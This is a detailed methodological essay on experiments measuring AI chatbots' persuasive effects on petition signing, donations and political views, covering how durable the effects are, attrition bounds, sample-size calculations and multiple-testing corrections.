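Someone who rates the drinks tax 80 out of 100 may never do anything to support it, while someone who rates it 55 may sign a petition for it because a friend asks. To infer behavior from ratings alone, researchers have to assume that whatever changes opinion also changes action, by a similar amount and in the same people. The largest experiments on AI and political action give some reason to doubt that assumption.

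### The gap between attitudes and actions

Psychologists have compared what people say with what they do for about 90 years. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and later behaviour across 426 studies. Squaring that figure shows that attitudes account for about 9% of the variation in what people do. Intentions predict behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.42. Even so, *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites research showing that roughly half of the people who intend to take up a healthy behaviour, such as exercising more, don't follow through.

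These correlations compare people with one another, but persuasion researchers need to know whether changing someone's attitude also changes what that person does. Conner and Norman describe a review of 87 interventions that successfully changed attitudes, by an average of 0.47 SD. Behaviour changed by 0.38 SD, so most of the change in attitude apparently carried over into behaviour.

But an intervention can also change behaviour without going through the attitude. A similar review of intentions suggests this is common. In 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions by an average of 0.66 SD, behaviour changed by 0.36 SD. In 15 others, intentions hardly changed (0.07 SD), yet behaviour changed by 0.20 SD. Experiments with larger effects on intentions still tended to have larger effects on behaviour (a correlation of 0.57).

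Strong attitudes also predict behaviour better than weak ones. Chatbots seem to change opinions most where people's views are weak, so the opinions they change may be the ones people are least likely to act on.

### Real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in April 2026 by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure both outcomes together. The team ran two experiments on 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions, ten across the two, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Each participant was randomly assigned one petition. Most then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as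 recycling.

Afterwards everyone rated the petition and the organisation again. To count as having signed, a participant then had to:

1. say that they wished to sign;
2. go to a separate web page;
3. enter their first name, last name and email address;
4. agree to receive emails from the organisation;
5. click "Sign this petition".

People could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The effects, compared with the neutral chat, were:

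| Outcome | September 2025 (8,000 responses) | March 2026 (9,950 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Gave charity money to the petition's sponsor rather than an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | Not measured |
| Clicks on a tedious fundraising task | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

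The signing effects are large. They are comparable to, and often larger than, those in the earlier randomised petition experiments the researchers reviewed, some of which used face-to-face canvassers. The models, prompts and two of the petitions changed between the two experiments, so the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months.

The AI had smaller effects on the other tasks, which demanded more of participants. In the first experiment, participants had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the AI persuaded them to give an average of 8p more. In the clicking task, each click raised 3p for the organisation, up to a limit of 100 clicks. The AI increased the average by 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

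One weakness is the control condition. Participants in the persuasion group spent several minutes discussing the petition's subject with a chatbot that asked them to sign. The control group got neither the arguments nor the request, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A third group, whose chatbot described the petition and asked for a signature without arguing for it, would show how much of the 19.7 points came from the request alone.

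### Do the most persuasive conversations produce the most signatures?

Both attitudes and signing rose on average, but the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

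Those strategies came from research on getting people to act. In one, the AI helped participants make an "if–then" plan for when and how they would sign. In another, it led them from agreeing with general values to making a specific pledge. In others, it stirred empathy and outrage, described the participant as someone who acts on their values, asked them to imagine regretting inaction, or gave evidence that individual actions make a difference. The seventh was the information prompt, and a combined prompt let the AI draw on all seven.

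| Strategy | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All seven combined | +23.7 |
| If–then plans | +21.2 |
| Escalating commitments | +20.6 |
| Information about the issue | +16.2 |

The other four strategies fell between the last two rows in the table. Information ranked last here, although it had been among the best strategies for changing attitudes. The researchers conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to AI's effect on behaviour.

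This conclusion is stronger than the correlations support. The correlation of 0.05, from 15 conditions, has a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the correlation of 0.18, from eight conditions, has one from −0.60 to 0.79. Pooling them gives a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51, so a moderately strong link is still possible.

Noise could hide an even stronger correlation. Each of the 15 conditions had only about 430 people, so chance would typically move its signing rate up or down by about 2 percentage points. If the true differences between conditions were also about 2 points, a true correlation of 0.57, as in the review of intentions, would look like 0.40. Noise was less of a problem in the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people per strategy, but the published test of the differences between strategies implies that about a third of the variation in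 signing was still due to chance. The strategies' effects on signing spanned only 7.5 points, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Their effects on attitudes ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD.

A narrow range like that isn't unusual. Utrecht University's *Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?* describes how Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken analyzed 1,149 studies and found that message design choices make little difference and often have unpredictable effects.

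The information prompt provides better evidence, because that comparison involves thousands of people rather than a handful of conditions. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a random selection of other prompts. The other prompts raised signing by 13 points, so a proportional increase from the information prompt would have been about 37 points, but the actual increase was 12. Participants' reports of how much they had learned also correlated with the effects on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but not with the effects on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). So the design could detect a strong link where there was one. The researchers explored these patterns after the fact in the first experiment, but preregistered the tests for the second.

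*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) provides the main evidence on the other side. Across 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, it found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to which messages would change behaviour more. This evidence is far broader than two experiments with one team's petitions, but it may not apply to ten-turn conversations with an AI.

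The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Psychologists who predict behaviour usually measure attitudes towards the behaviour itself, for example by asking whether signing this petition would be good or bad. The AI experiments measured support for the petition and for its sponsor. A person can strongly support nuclear disarmament and still dislike giving their email address to a campaign group. A question about signing, asked just before the request, might have predicted the signatures much better.

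### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

The researchers' explanation is that changing people's minds differs from prompting them to act. They split participants into those who already supported the petition (scoring above 5 on a seven-point scale) and everyone else. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among the non-supporters, and the effects on behaviour among the supporters. Political scientists draw the same distinction between persuasion, which wins people over, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

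A ceiling effect could produce half of this pattern, since supporters have little room left to move up the attitude scale. The researchers ran a robustness check and concluded that the ceiling doesn't explain the difference between supporters and non-supporters, but the check didn't cover the correlations across conditions.

Neither the check nor the correlations rule out the possibility that people sign only once their support reaches a certain level. If that level is 6 on the scale, a chatbot that moves an opponent from 2 to 4 has twice the effect on attitudes of one that moves a mild supporter from 5 to 6, but only the second wins a signature. The change in attitude would still have caused that signature, even though average attitude change predicted signing poorly. A team could test this by plotting the signing rate against people's final ratings, separately for the treatment and control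 groups. If the AI works only by raising support, people with the same final rating should sign at about the same rate in both groups. If it also mobilises people, those who talked to it should sign more often at every rating. The test isn't conclusive, because people whom the AI moved to a rating may differ in other ways from people who already held it.

The split between supporters and non-supporters matters to campaigns. A campaign trying to win a referendum needs to persuade opponents and the undecided, and it can learn most of what it needs from measuring attitudes. If a campaign needs 100,000 signatures instead, it can ignore its opponents and concentrate on getting sympathisers to sign. An attitude study could easily find that a chatbot has no effect on sympathisers even when the chatbot is getting thousands of them to act.

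### Competing for donations

In the last of their 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, run two months later, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could also beat professionals at raising money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had also supplied canvassers for the policy conversations. They chose Save the Children as the charity because AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation, usually lasting about ten minutes, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

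Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6, or about 21p and 7p per person. The AI's lead of 14.7 points has an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so there is little doubt that it raised more than the canvassers did. The claim that it was over three times as effective is much less precise. The control group had only 341 people, and the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. Adding the AI's 14.7-point lead to each end of that range makes the AI between about two and eleven times as effective.

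Compared with the canvassers, the AI raised the share of people who gave something by 6.0 percentage points, and its donors gave 12.9 percentage points more of the bonus. The second figure is harder to interpret because it leaves out people who gave nothing, so the groups it compares were not randomly assigned. The AI may have persuaded people whom the canvassers would not have, and those extra donors may differ from the other donors.

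*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a £97 lottery prize people would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who got no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, yet people rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the humans' advice, by 0.91 SD.

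Nobody had told this AI to persuade, so the result isn't evidence that AI can't. When it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36, so there was little reason for donations to differ. The result does show that asking people how convincing they found a chatbot is a poor way to predict what they will do. The model's stated preferences were also a poor guide to its advice. When the researchers put the decision to it directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

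### Other people's money

In both studies by Hackenburg and his colleagues, participants gave away a bonus that the researchers had just promised them. People may be more generous with such money than with their wages, which would inflate the amount given in every group. It would inflate the treatment effect only if the AI could more easily persuade people to give away a windfall than their savings. That seems likely, but neither study tested it.

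The April experiments offer a partial check, because they randomised the size of the bonus. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the AI raised donations by 12p, or about 4% of the average bonus, close to the 4.9% across all sizes. The effect therefore persists when the bonus is a few pounds, though £4 is still a small windfall.

A lottery lets researchers offer larger sums, though most participants will never receive or give up anything. If one person in Maier and colleagues' study won the £97, the prize was worth an average of about 23p to each of the 420 or so people making the decision. Pledging the entire prize would therefore have cost them less, on average, than the small sums in the other studies.

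*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot set out to steer them, compared with about 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. To give the choice a real consequence, the researchers then let participants keep the product or take cash instead. They expected anyone who had picked it only to humour the chatbot to take the cash.

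### Choosing an endpoint

The thing a study measures at the end is its endpoint. This table ranks the common ones roughly from the cheapest and least realistic to the most costly and realistic:

| Endpoint | Cost to the participant | What researchers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | None | Whether people say they will act | Whether they follow through |
| Click on a link | A second or two | Whether people are curious | Whether they support the cause |
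| Mock social media post | A minute's writing, with no audience | What people would say in their own words | Whether they would say it to friends |
| Real petition | Name, email address and future emails | Whether people take a small real step | Whether they would do anything harder |
| Donation from a study bonus | Part of a windfall | Whether people give up something they could keep | Whether they would give their own money |
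| Donation of their own money | A real loss | How much the cause is worth to them | Whether those who gave nothing were unmoved or just short of money |
| Vote | A trip to the polls, or a postal ballot | Whether persuasion reaches elections | How any one person voted |

Stated intentions are the easiest to inflate. In *When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior*, Ji (2026) warns that they may be misleading when participants can work out that a study is trying to persuade them. Whether intentions are good enough depends on the purpose. When critics argued that research on climate campaigns must measure behaviour, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) agreed in *Reply to Dablander et al* that changing behaviour is a key goal but denied that it is the only valid one. O'Keefe's evidence supports using intentions to choose between two messages, but not treating a 10-point rise in intentions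 as a 10-point rise in action.

An endpoint's name can make it sound more realistic than it is. In Google DeepMind's study, Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether they were willing to sign a petition, a measure closer to a stated intention than to the five steps in the April experiments. They also invented the campaign groups. This need not spoil a donation task, since people who believe they are giving up part of their bonus face the same decision whether or not the group is real, but it adds something participants might recognize as fake.

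Studies with demanding endpoints can miss real effects. Few people will give £50 of their own money after a chat with a stranger, so even a real effect may be too small to detect without an enormous sample. A sensible compromise is to use one easy endpoint and one demanding one, and to record every step between them. In a petition study, that means reporting how many people said they wanted to sign as well as how many finished signing. If the AI raises the first number much more than the second, it is mostly producing intentions that people don't act on.

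People worry most about votes, which researchers cannot observe directly. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports effects on how likely people were to vote and whom they would choose, but these are answers to survey questions, so they belong in the first row of the table. American researchers can check official records to see whether someone voted, but not for whom. To measure vote choice without relying on what people say, a team would have to offer the chatbot in a randomly chosen half of the precincts and compare the official counts between the two halves.

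## Testing whether the effect lasts

Another advantage of official vote counts over survey answers is that people vote days or weeks after talking to a chatbot. Most AI persuasion studies take their final measurement within minutes, when participants still remember the arguments well and haven't yet heard a reply to them. The drinks-tax chatbot's 8-point effect might last until a referendum a month later, or it might disappear within days. Durability is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later measurement, so if 3.2 of the 8 points remain after a month, durability is 40%.

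### Why some changes of mind last

The most influential theory of persistence is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. It holds that people sometimes think an argument through and sometimes rely on a superficial cue, such as an attractive speaker. Either can change a person's mind immediately, but the change should last longer when the person has thought the argument through. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) argues that a conversation with an AI should have lasting effects because people have to put their views into words and respond to objections. However, a chatbot that produces 300 fluent words in a second may persuade people because it looks like an expert, which is a superficial cue, and the effect may then be shorter-lived.

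In Sheen's second experiment, attitude change was greater among people who remembered the chat vividly, but not among those who remembered the argument accurately. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a memory test is a poor substitute for measuring the attitude again.

An effect may also fade because people hear opposing arguments after the study. Someone newly persuaded to support the drinks tax, for example, may see a soft-drinks company's advertisement the next day. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) suggests that persuasion may be short-lived when people are likely to encounter conflicting information in everyday life. If so, the same chatbot's effect could last longer on an obscure policy than in a presidential race.

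Earlier research on advertising and news gives a rough idea of how long persuasion might last. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that the effects of campaign advertisements fade fairly quickly, but also a study in which the effect halved over ten days and then held steady for up to a month. In their own experiments, people read or watched partisan coverage of marijuana or the break-up of technology companies, and some effects were still detectable about a week later. Psychologists once proposed a "sleeper effect", in which persuasion appears only after a delay, but later researchers found it only in limited circumstances.

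### The canvassing study that fell apart

In December 2014, *Science* published a study that appeared to show lasting persuasion. Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia, reported that a 20-minute doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser made voters much warmer towards gay people, and that the change lasted over a year.

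David Broockman, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had seen LaCour's results before publication and wanted to run his own version of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025). He and Joshua Kalla launched a pilot in May 2015, and far fewer people responded than LaCour had reported. They contacted the survey firm they believed he had used, hoping to copy its methods. The firm said it had never heard of the project or employed the person they asked for.

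Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, list eight problems with the data. Several concern the follow-up surveys:

- The study used a "feeling thermometer", a 0–100 rating of warmth that people answer inconsistently from one week to the next. In one of LaCour's two samples, the first ratings and the treatment group together accounted for 92.5% of the variation in the second ratings.
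- Real respondents cluster on certain numbers, especially 50. LaCour's did so in the first survey but in none of the later ones.
- The changes in ratings followed a perfect bell curve, without one clear exception among thousands of people.
- The starting ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey, though the voters supposedly came from two unusual samples in Los Angeles County.

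Anyone could produce nearly the same data by taking the national survey's ratings and adding random noise for each follow-up. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May, four days after Broockman and Kalla first told him their concerns. Broockman and colleagues report that by then LaCour had confessed to falsely describing at least some details of the data collection. The journal retracted the paper soon afterwards, PBS reported.

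Broockman and Kalla went on to find a durable effect of their own. They worked with canvassers in Miami who hoped to reduce prejudice against transgender people. They wrote to 68,378 registered voters, inviting them to take a general opinion survey, and 1,825 did. This response rate was under 3%, whereas LaCour had reported over 12%. They then randomly assigned respondents' households to a visit about transgender people or one about recycling, and 501 people came to the door. In the conversations about transgender people, which took about ten minutes, canvassers asked people to recall being judged for being different and to consider what they might learn from that about transgender people's lives.

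Follow-up surveys went out after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, with a few questions on transgender people hidden among dozens of others. People who had the conversation felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on the feeling thermometer and remained more accepting than the recycling group in every survey. At three months, 385 of the 501 were still responding.

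The effect on policy views was less certain. Support for a law against discrimination didn't differ between the groups until the six-week survey, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. The gap was then 0.36 on a scale from −3 to +3. Both groups also watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both, but the gap remained, at 0.40. By three months the advertisement's effect had worn off and the gap was 0.30, just large enough to pass a one-sided significance test.

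Nobody measured attitudes on the doorstep, so the share of the immediate effect that survived is unknown. This matters little to campaigners, who want to know the effect after three months.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

The most durable AI persuasion result on a contested belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic. Two months later, average belief was within 0.03 points of its level just after the chat, with an uncertainty interval of about 2.3 points either way.

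*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), by the same researchers, tested what the immediate effect depends on. Of the changes tested, only forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence reduced the effect substantially. This fits the idea that people were thinking the arguments through, but the main outcome was belief right after the chat, so these experiments don't retest the two-month result.

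AI's effects on political views fade much faster. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's effect on policy views had more than halved after a month. According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third of the effect remained in Lin and colleagues' study of the American election. The immediate effect was only 2 to 3 points, so a point or less was left. Gains in warmth towards the other party may fade even faster. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that a five-minute chat raised warmth by 9.75 points, or 0.46 SD, but only about 0.15 SD of that gain remained a week later.

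The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders. In September, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated their policy issues again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). In the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

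| What the AI tried to change | Study | Time since the chat | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2 months | About 100% |
| Warmth towards the other party | *Synthetic Contact with AI*, 2026 | 1 week | About 33% |
| Preference between candidates | Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | About 33% |
| Views on policies | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
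| Views on policies | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The two policy results suggest that decay is fast at first and then slows. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, about 0.01% of it would be left after ten months, not 14%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate from a single follow-up.

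The evidence doesn't establish that the AI's effects fade more slowly than the human persuaders'. The AI kept 14% of its immediate effect and the humans kept 5%, but dividing the intervals at follow-up by the immediate effects gives overlapping ranges of roughly 3% to 26% for the AI and −15% to 26% for the humans. The finding that the AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans at follow-up is well supported.

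Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 are harder to interpret, because polite answers and real opinions that people later abandoned would both show up as decay.

The studies differ in too many ways to show why conspiracy beliefs stayed down when political views returned to where they started. Perhaps people rarely hear a rebuttal of a specific point about the moon landings, whereas they hear about immigration all the time. Or perhaps the people discussing conspiracy theories thought harder, because they had chosen the theory and supplied the evidence themselves. A team could test the first explanation by sending a random half of its participants the opposing case a few days after the chat.

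Some smaller studies also report little or no decay. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a retention ratio of 1.02 after two weeks, but with 400 participants, the interval includes a loss of about half. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the gap between the persuasive and neutral chatbots was slightly larger after two weeks than at first. That analysis covered about 50 people and removed two outliers, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

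### When people don't come back

Sheen's first experiment illustrates two common problems. GPT-3.5 argued for a legal market in kidneys, and participants rated the idea again after one, seven and 18 weeks. The difference from the control group, which is the proper comparison, was significant after one week but not after seven or 18. Sheen counts the persuasion as lasting because, at 18 weeks, those who had talked to the AI were still significantly more favourable than at the start, by 0.32 points on a nine-point scale. The sample had also shrunk from 632 to 350, too few to distinguish a small lasting effect from none.

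Drop-out does more than shrink the sample. Suppose a chatbot has an immediate effect of 10 points, and a month later the effect is 4 points among the 60% of participants who return. It would be natural to report a durability of 40%, but that assumes the missing people are like the others. The effect among everyone is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × the effect among those who left:

| Effect among the 40% who left | Effect among everyone | Share of the original 10 points |
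|---|---|---|
| 0 (they kept nothing) | 2.4 | 24% |
| 4 (they are like those who returned) | 4.0 | 40% |
| 10 (they kept everything) | 6.4 | 64% |

Durability is between 24% and 64% if the people who dropped out kept between none and all of a 10-point effect. If the chatbot had eventually pushed them 6 points the other way, the overall effect would be zero. Without any assumptions, the missing people in one group could all be at 0 and those in the other all at 100, so the effect could be anywhere from −37.6 to 42.4 points. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about the missing people.

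In 2024, Costello and colleagues made the pessimistic assumption that the 14% of people who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original beliefs. This left an effect of 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the immediate effect. Under the same assumption, the AI's 1.9-point effect in the ten-month policy results, where about 69% of people returned for the follow-up, would fall to about 1.3 points.

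The starting figure should also come from the people who returned for the follow-up. If they had initially moved by only 7 points, they kept 4 of those 7, or 57%. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided comparing different groups in 2026 by calculating the immediate and later effects from the same conversations.

If more people return in one group than in the other, perhaps because the chatbot annoyed some of them, even the 4-point effect among those who return may be wrong. Suppose 60% of the persuaded group and 66% of the control group come back. The extra returners make up 6 ÷ 66, or 9%, of the control group's returners. Nobody knows which people they are, so the team recalculates the effect twice, first without the 9% of control returners who gave the highest ratings, then without the 9% who gave the lowest instead. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, this shifts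 the control average by 5.4 points either way, so the effect lies between −1.4 and 9.4. Adjusting for first ratings that correlate at 0.8 with the later ones narrows the range to 0.8 to 7.2.

These limits are called Lee bounds. They assume that the chatbot didn't make some people more likely to return and others less likely. They apply only to people who would have returned whichever group they were in, so a team still needs the first table for everyone else.

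### Planning the follow-up

For the drinks-tax study, the team should put a few minutes of unrelated questions between the chat and the first rating after it. Sheen used a short personality questionnaire for this. The delay stops people from answering with the chatbot's last sentence still in their heads, but it doesn't show whether the effect lasts into the next week.

Researchers could survey participants again after a week, a month and three months. Three follow-ups are much better than one because effects seem to fade unevenly, and each has to include the control group. A team that expects only 40% of an effect to survive needs about six times as many people at follow-up to detect it as reliably as the original effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25).

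The later surveys should look like a separate study. Researchers can place the tax question among dozens of others, as in Miami, and give the survey a different title and no mention of the chatbot. People then have less reason to stick to their earlier answer or to please the researchers.

The team should preregister how it will handle drop-out. The rule might read: "We will report the effect among those who return, the effect if those who do not return kept none of it, and Lee bounds if return rates differ by more than two percentage points." Without such a rule, the team may be tempted to pick whichever method gives the most impressive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister their 2026 follow-up, though they report that return rates were similar for AI and human persuaders, and that the AI's advantage remained under both reweighting and bounds.

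### One conversation or many

These figures all measure how much of an effect remains after a single study. But people who use chatbots talk to them repeatedly, and how fast the effect of one conversation fades isn't enough to predict the effect of many. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of persuasive conversations over time, notes that existing studies often measure only the immediate shift after one exposure.

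Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points, 40% of any effect remains after each month, and people talk to it once a month. If every conversation adds another 10 points, the effect measured just after each one rises from 10 to 14 to 15.6 and levels off at about 16.7. If later conversations add only 4 points each because people have heard the arguments before, the effect falls from 10 to 8 to 7.2 and levels off at about 6.7. A study of a single conversation can't distinguish these two cases, even with a perfect follow-up.

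Research on partisan media tends to support the second pattern. Baum and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second exposure added less than the first, and another in which it added nothing.

To test this properly, a team would randomise whether people talk to the persuasive chatbot in the first month and, separately, in the second. It would then check whether the second conversation has a smaller effect on people who had the first. The difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of an ordinary treatment effect. If the second conversation adds 10 points for people who missed the first but 6 for people who had it, detecting the 4-point gap requires about 25 times as many people as detecting the 10-point effect. Baum and colleagues faced the same problem with much smaller effects, and concluded that an adequate experiment would need an unrealistic number of respondents.

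A cheaper design randomly assigns people to have no persuasive conversations, one, or one a month for four months, and compares the groups at the end. This measures the combined effect of the four monthly conversations, but it can't establish whether the effect of each conversation depends on the previous one.

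## Sample size, preregistration and replication

Before recruiting anyone, a team can work out how many participants it needs, whether it plans to study a single conversation or repeated ones.

### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. With two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

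n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 × SD² ÷ d²

people, where d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the choice of 80% power. For a yes/no question, SD² equals p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes, so it is 0.25 when opinion is evenly split.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
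| Yes/no question, evenly split | 5 percentage points | 1,570 |
| Yes/no question, evenly split | 2 percentage points | 9,800 |
| 0–100 scale, SD of 30 | 2 points | 3,530 |
| The same scale, adjusting for a first answer correlated at 0.8 | 2 points | 1,270 |

The team should set d at the smallest effect it cares about. Copying the effect from an earlier paper is risky, because published effects tend to be too large. The formula gives only the number of people who must finish the study, and it doesn't account for variation between issues.

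A null result from a small study may be very weak evidence that there is no effect. With 150 people per group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is almost 7 points either way.

### Subgroups and rankings

The drinks-tax study needs about 220 people per group, or 440 in all, to detect its 8-point effect. Suppose half the sample is under 40, and the true effect is 10 points for them and 6 points for everyone else. The 4-point difference is an interaction, half the size of the main effect.

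Each age group's effect is estimated from half the sample, so its variance is double that of the main effect. Subtracting one effect from the other adds their variances, so the gap has four times the variance and twice the standard error of the main effect. The gap is also half as large as the main effect, so the study must cut that standard error to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many people, or about 7,070. If the subgroup of interest were only a tenth of the sample, it would need about 44 times as many.

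A team that looks for the gap with its original 440 people has roughly an 11% chance of finding it. To be statistically significant, the estimated gap would have to be at least 11 points, nearly three times the true gap. Surprising subgroup results from modest samples are therefore usually either false or exaggerated.

Rankings of models have a similar problem, because the gaps between models are much smaller than the models' effects. Chen and colleagues' August 2025 survey had about 1,000 people per model on each issue. On immigration, first-place Claude Sonnet 4 led last-place Grok 4 by only 3.6 percentage points. The margin of error on the gap between any two models is roughly 3 to 4 points, so this result alone barely separates first place from last.

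Repeating the test strengthens the evidence that Claude models were the most persuasive. A Claude model came first on both issues in August and on both again in November. If the four companies' models were equally persuasive, the same company would come first all four times by chance about 1 time in 64. Grok came last three times out of four. The order of the GPT and Gemini models remains uncertain.

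Drop-out also matters more for rankings. In August, 2.0% of the people assigned to Claude gave no final answer, compared with 0.25% in the placebo group. At worst, drop-out at that rate could shift an effect by about 2 points, which hardly matters when the effect is 22 points but could reverse a ranking.

### What preregistration fixes

Preregistration means publicly recording hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before seeing the data. It stops researchers from trying several outcomes and reporting only the one that worked, and it lets readers see which predictions failed. Argyle and colleagues predicted that persuasion would increase from a generic message to a personalised message, then a direct argument in conversation, then a "motivational interview", in which the AI draws out people's own reasons to change. The motivational interview was often the weakest of the four. Without the recorded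 prediction, the researchers could easily have presented that result as consistent with theory.

A preregistered study can still have a poor control group or a badly worded question, and its most interesting result may fall outside the plan. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) preregistered their analysis of model size across all models together, but not the split between models they had trained uniformly, where larger models were more persuasive, and commercial models, where size made no clear difference. The split is sensible and they label it properly, but the argument that size matters less among commercial models depends on it.

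Researchers can also be right to depart from their plan. Chen and colleagues had planned to pool their November results with a method that assumes each model has one true effect across all issues and both sides of the argument. They switched to a method that lets the effect vary, disclosed the change, and reported that their conclusions held under both methods. The second method tends to give wider intervals, so the switch is unlikely to have made the results look stronger.

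The preregistration for an AI study should state the exact version of each model and what the researchers will do if a model refuses to argue, the developer updates a model partway through the study, or one condition fails to load.

### Many tests, a few false alarms

Suppose a team tests four models with two prompts on two issues and two outcomes, which makes 32 comparisons with the control group. If none of the chatbots has any effect, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the team should expect 1.6 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Tests that share a control group aren't independent, which lowers that chance, but the expected number stays at 1.6.

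The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 32 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0016, and keeping 80% power takes about twice as many people. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It aims to keep false positives to 5% of the results that a team declares significant, on average. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Here is how that works with five tests:

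| p-value | Below 0.05, uncorrected | Below 0.01, Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted under Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Yes | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.012 | Yes | No | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.028 | Yes | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | Yes | No | 0.04 | No |
| 0.300 | No | No | 0.05 | No |

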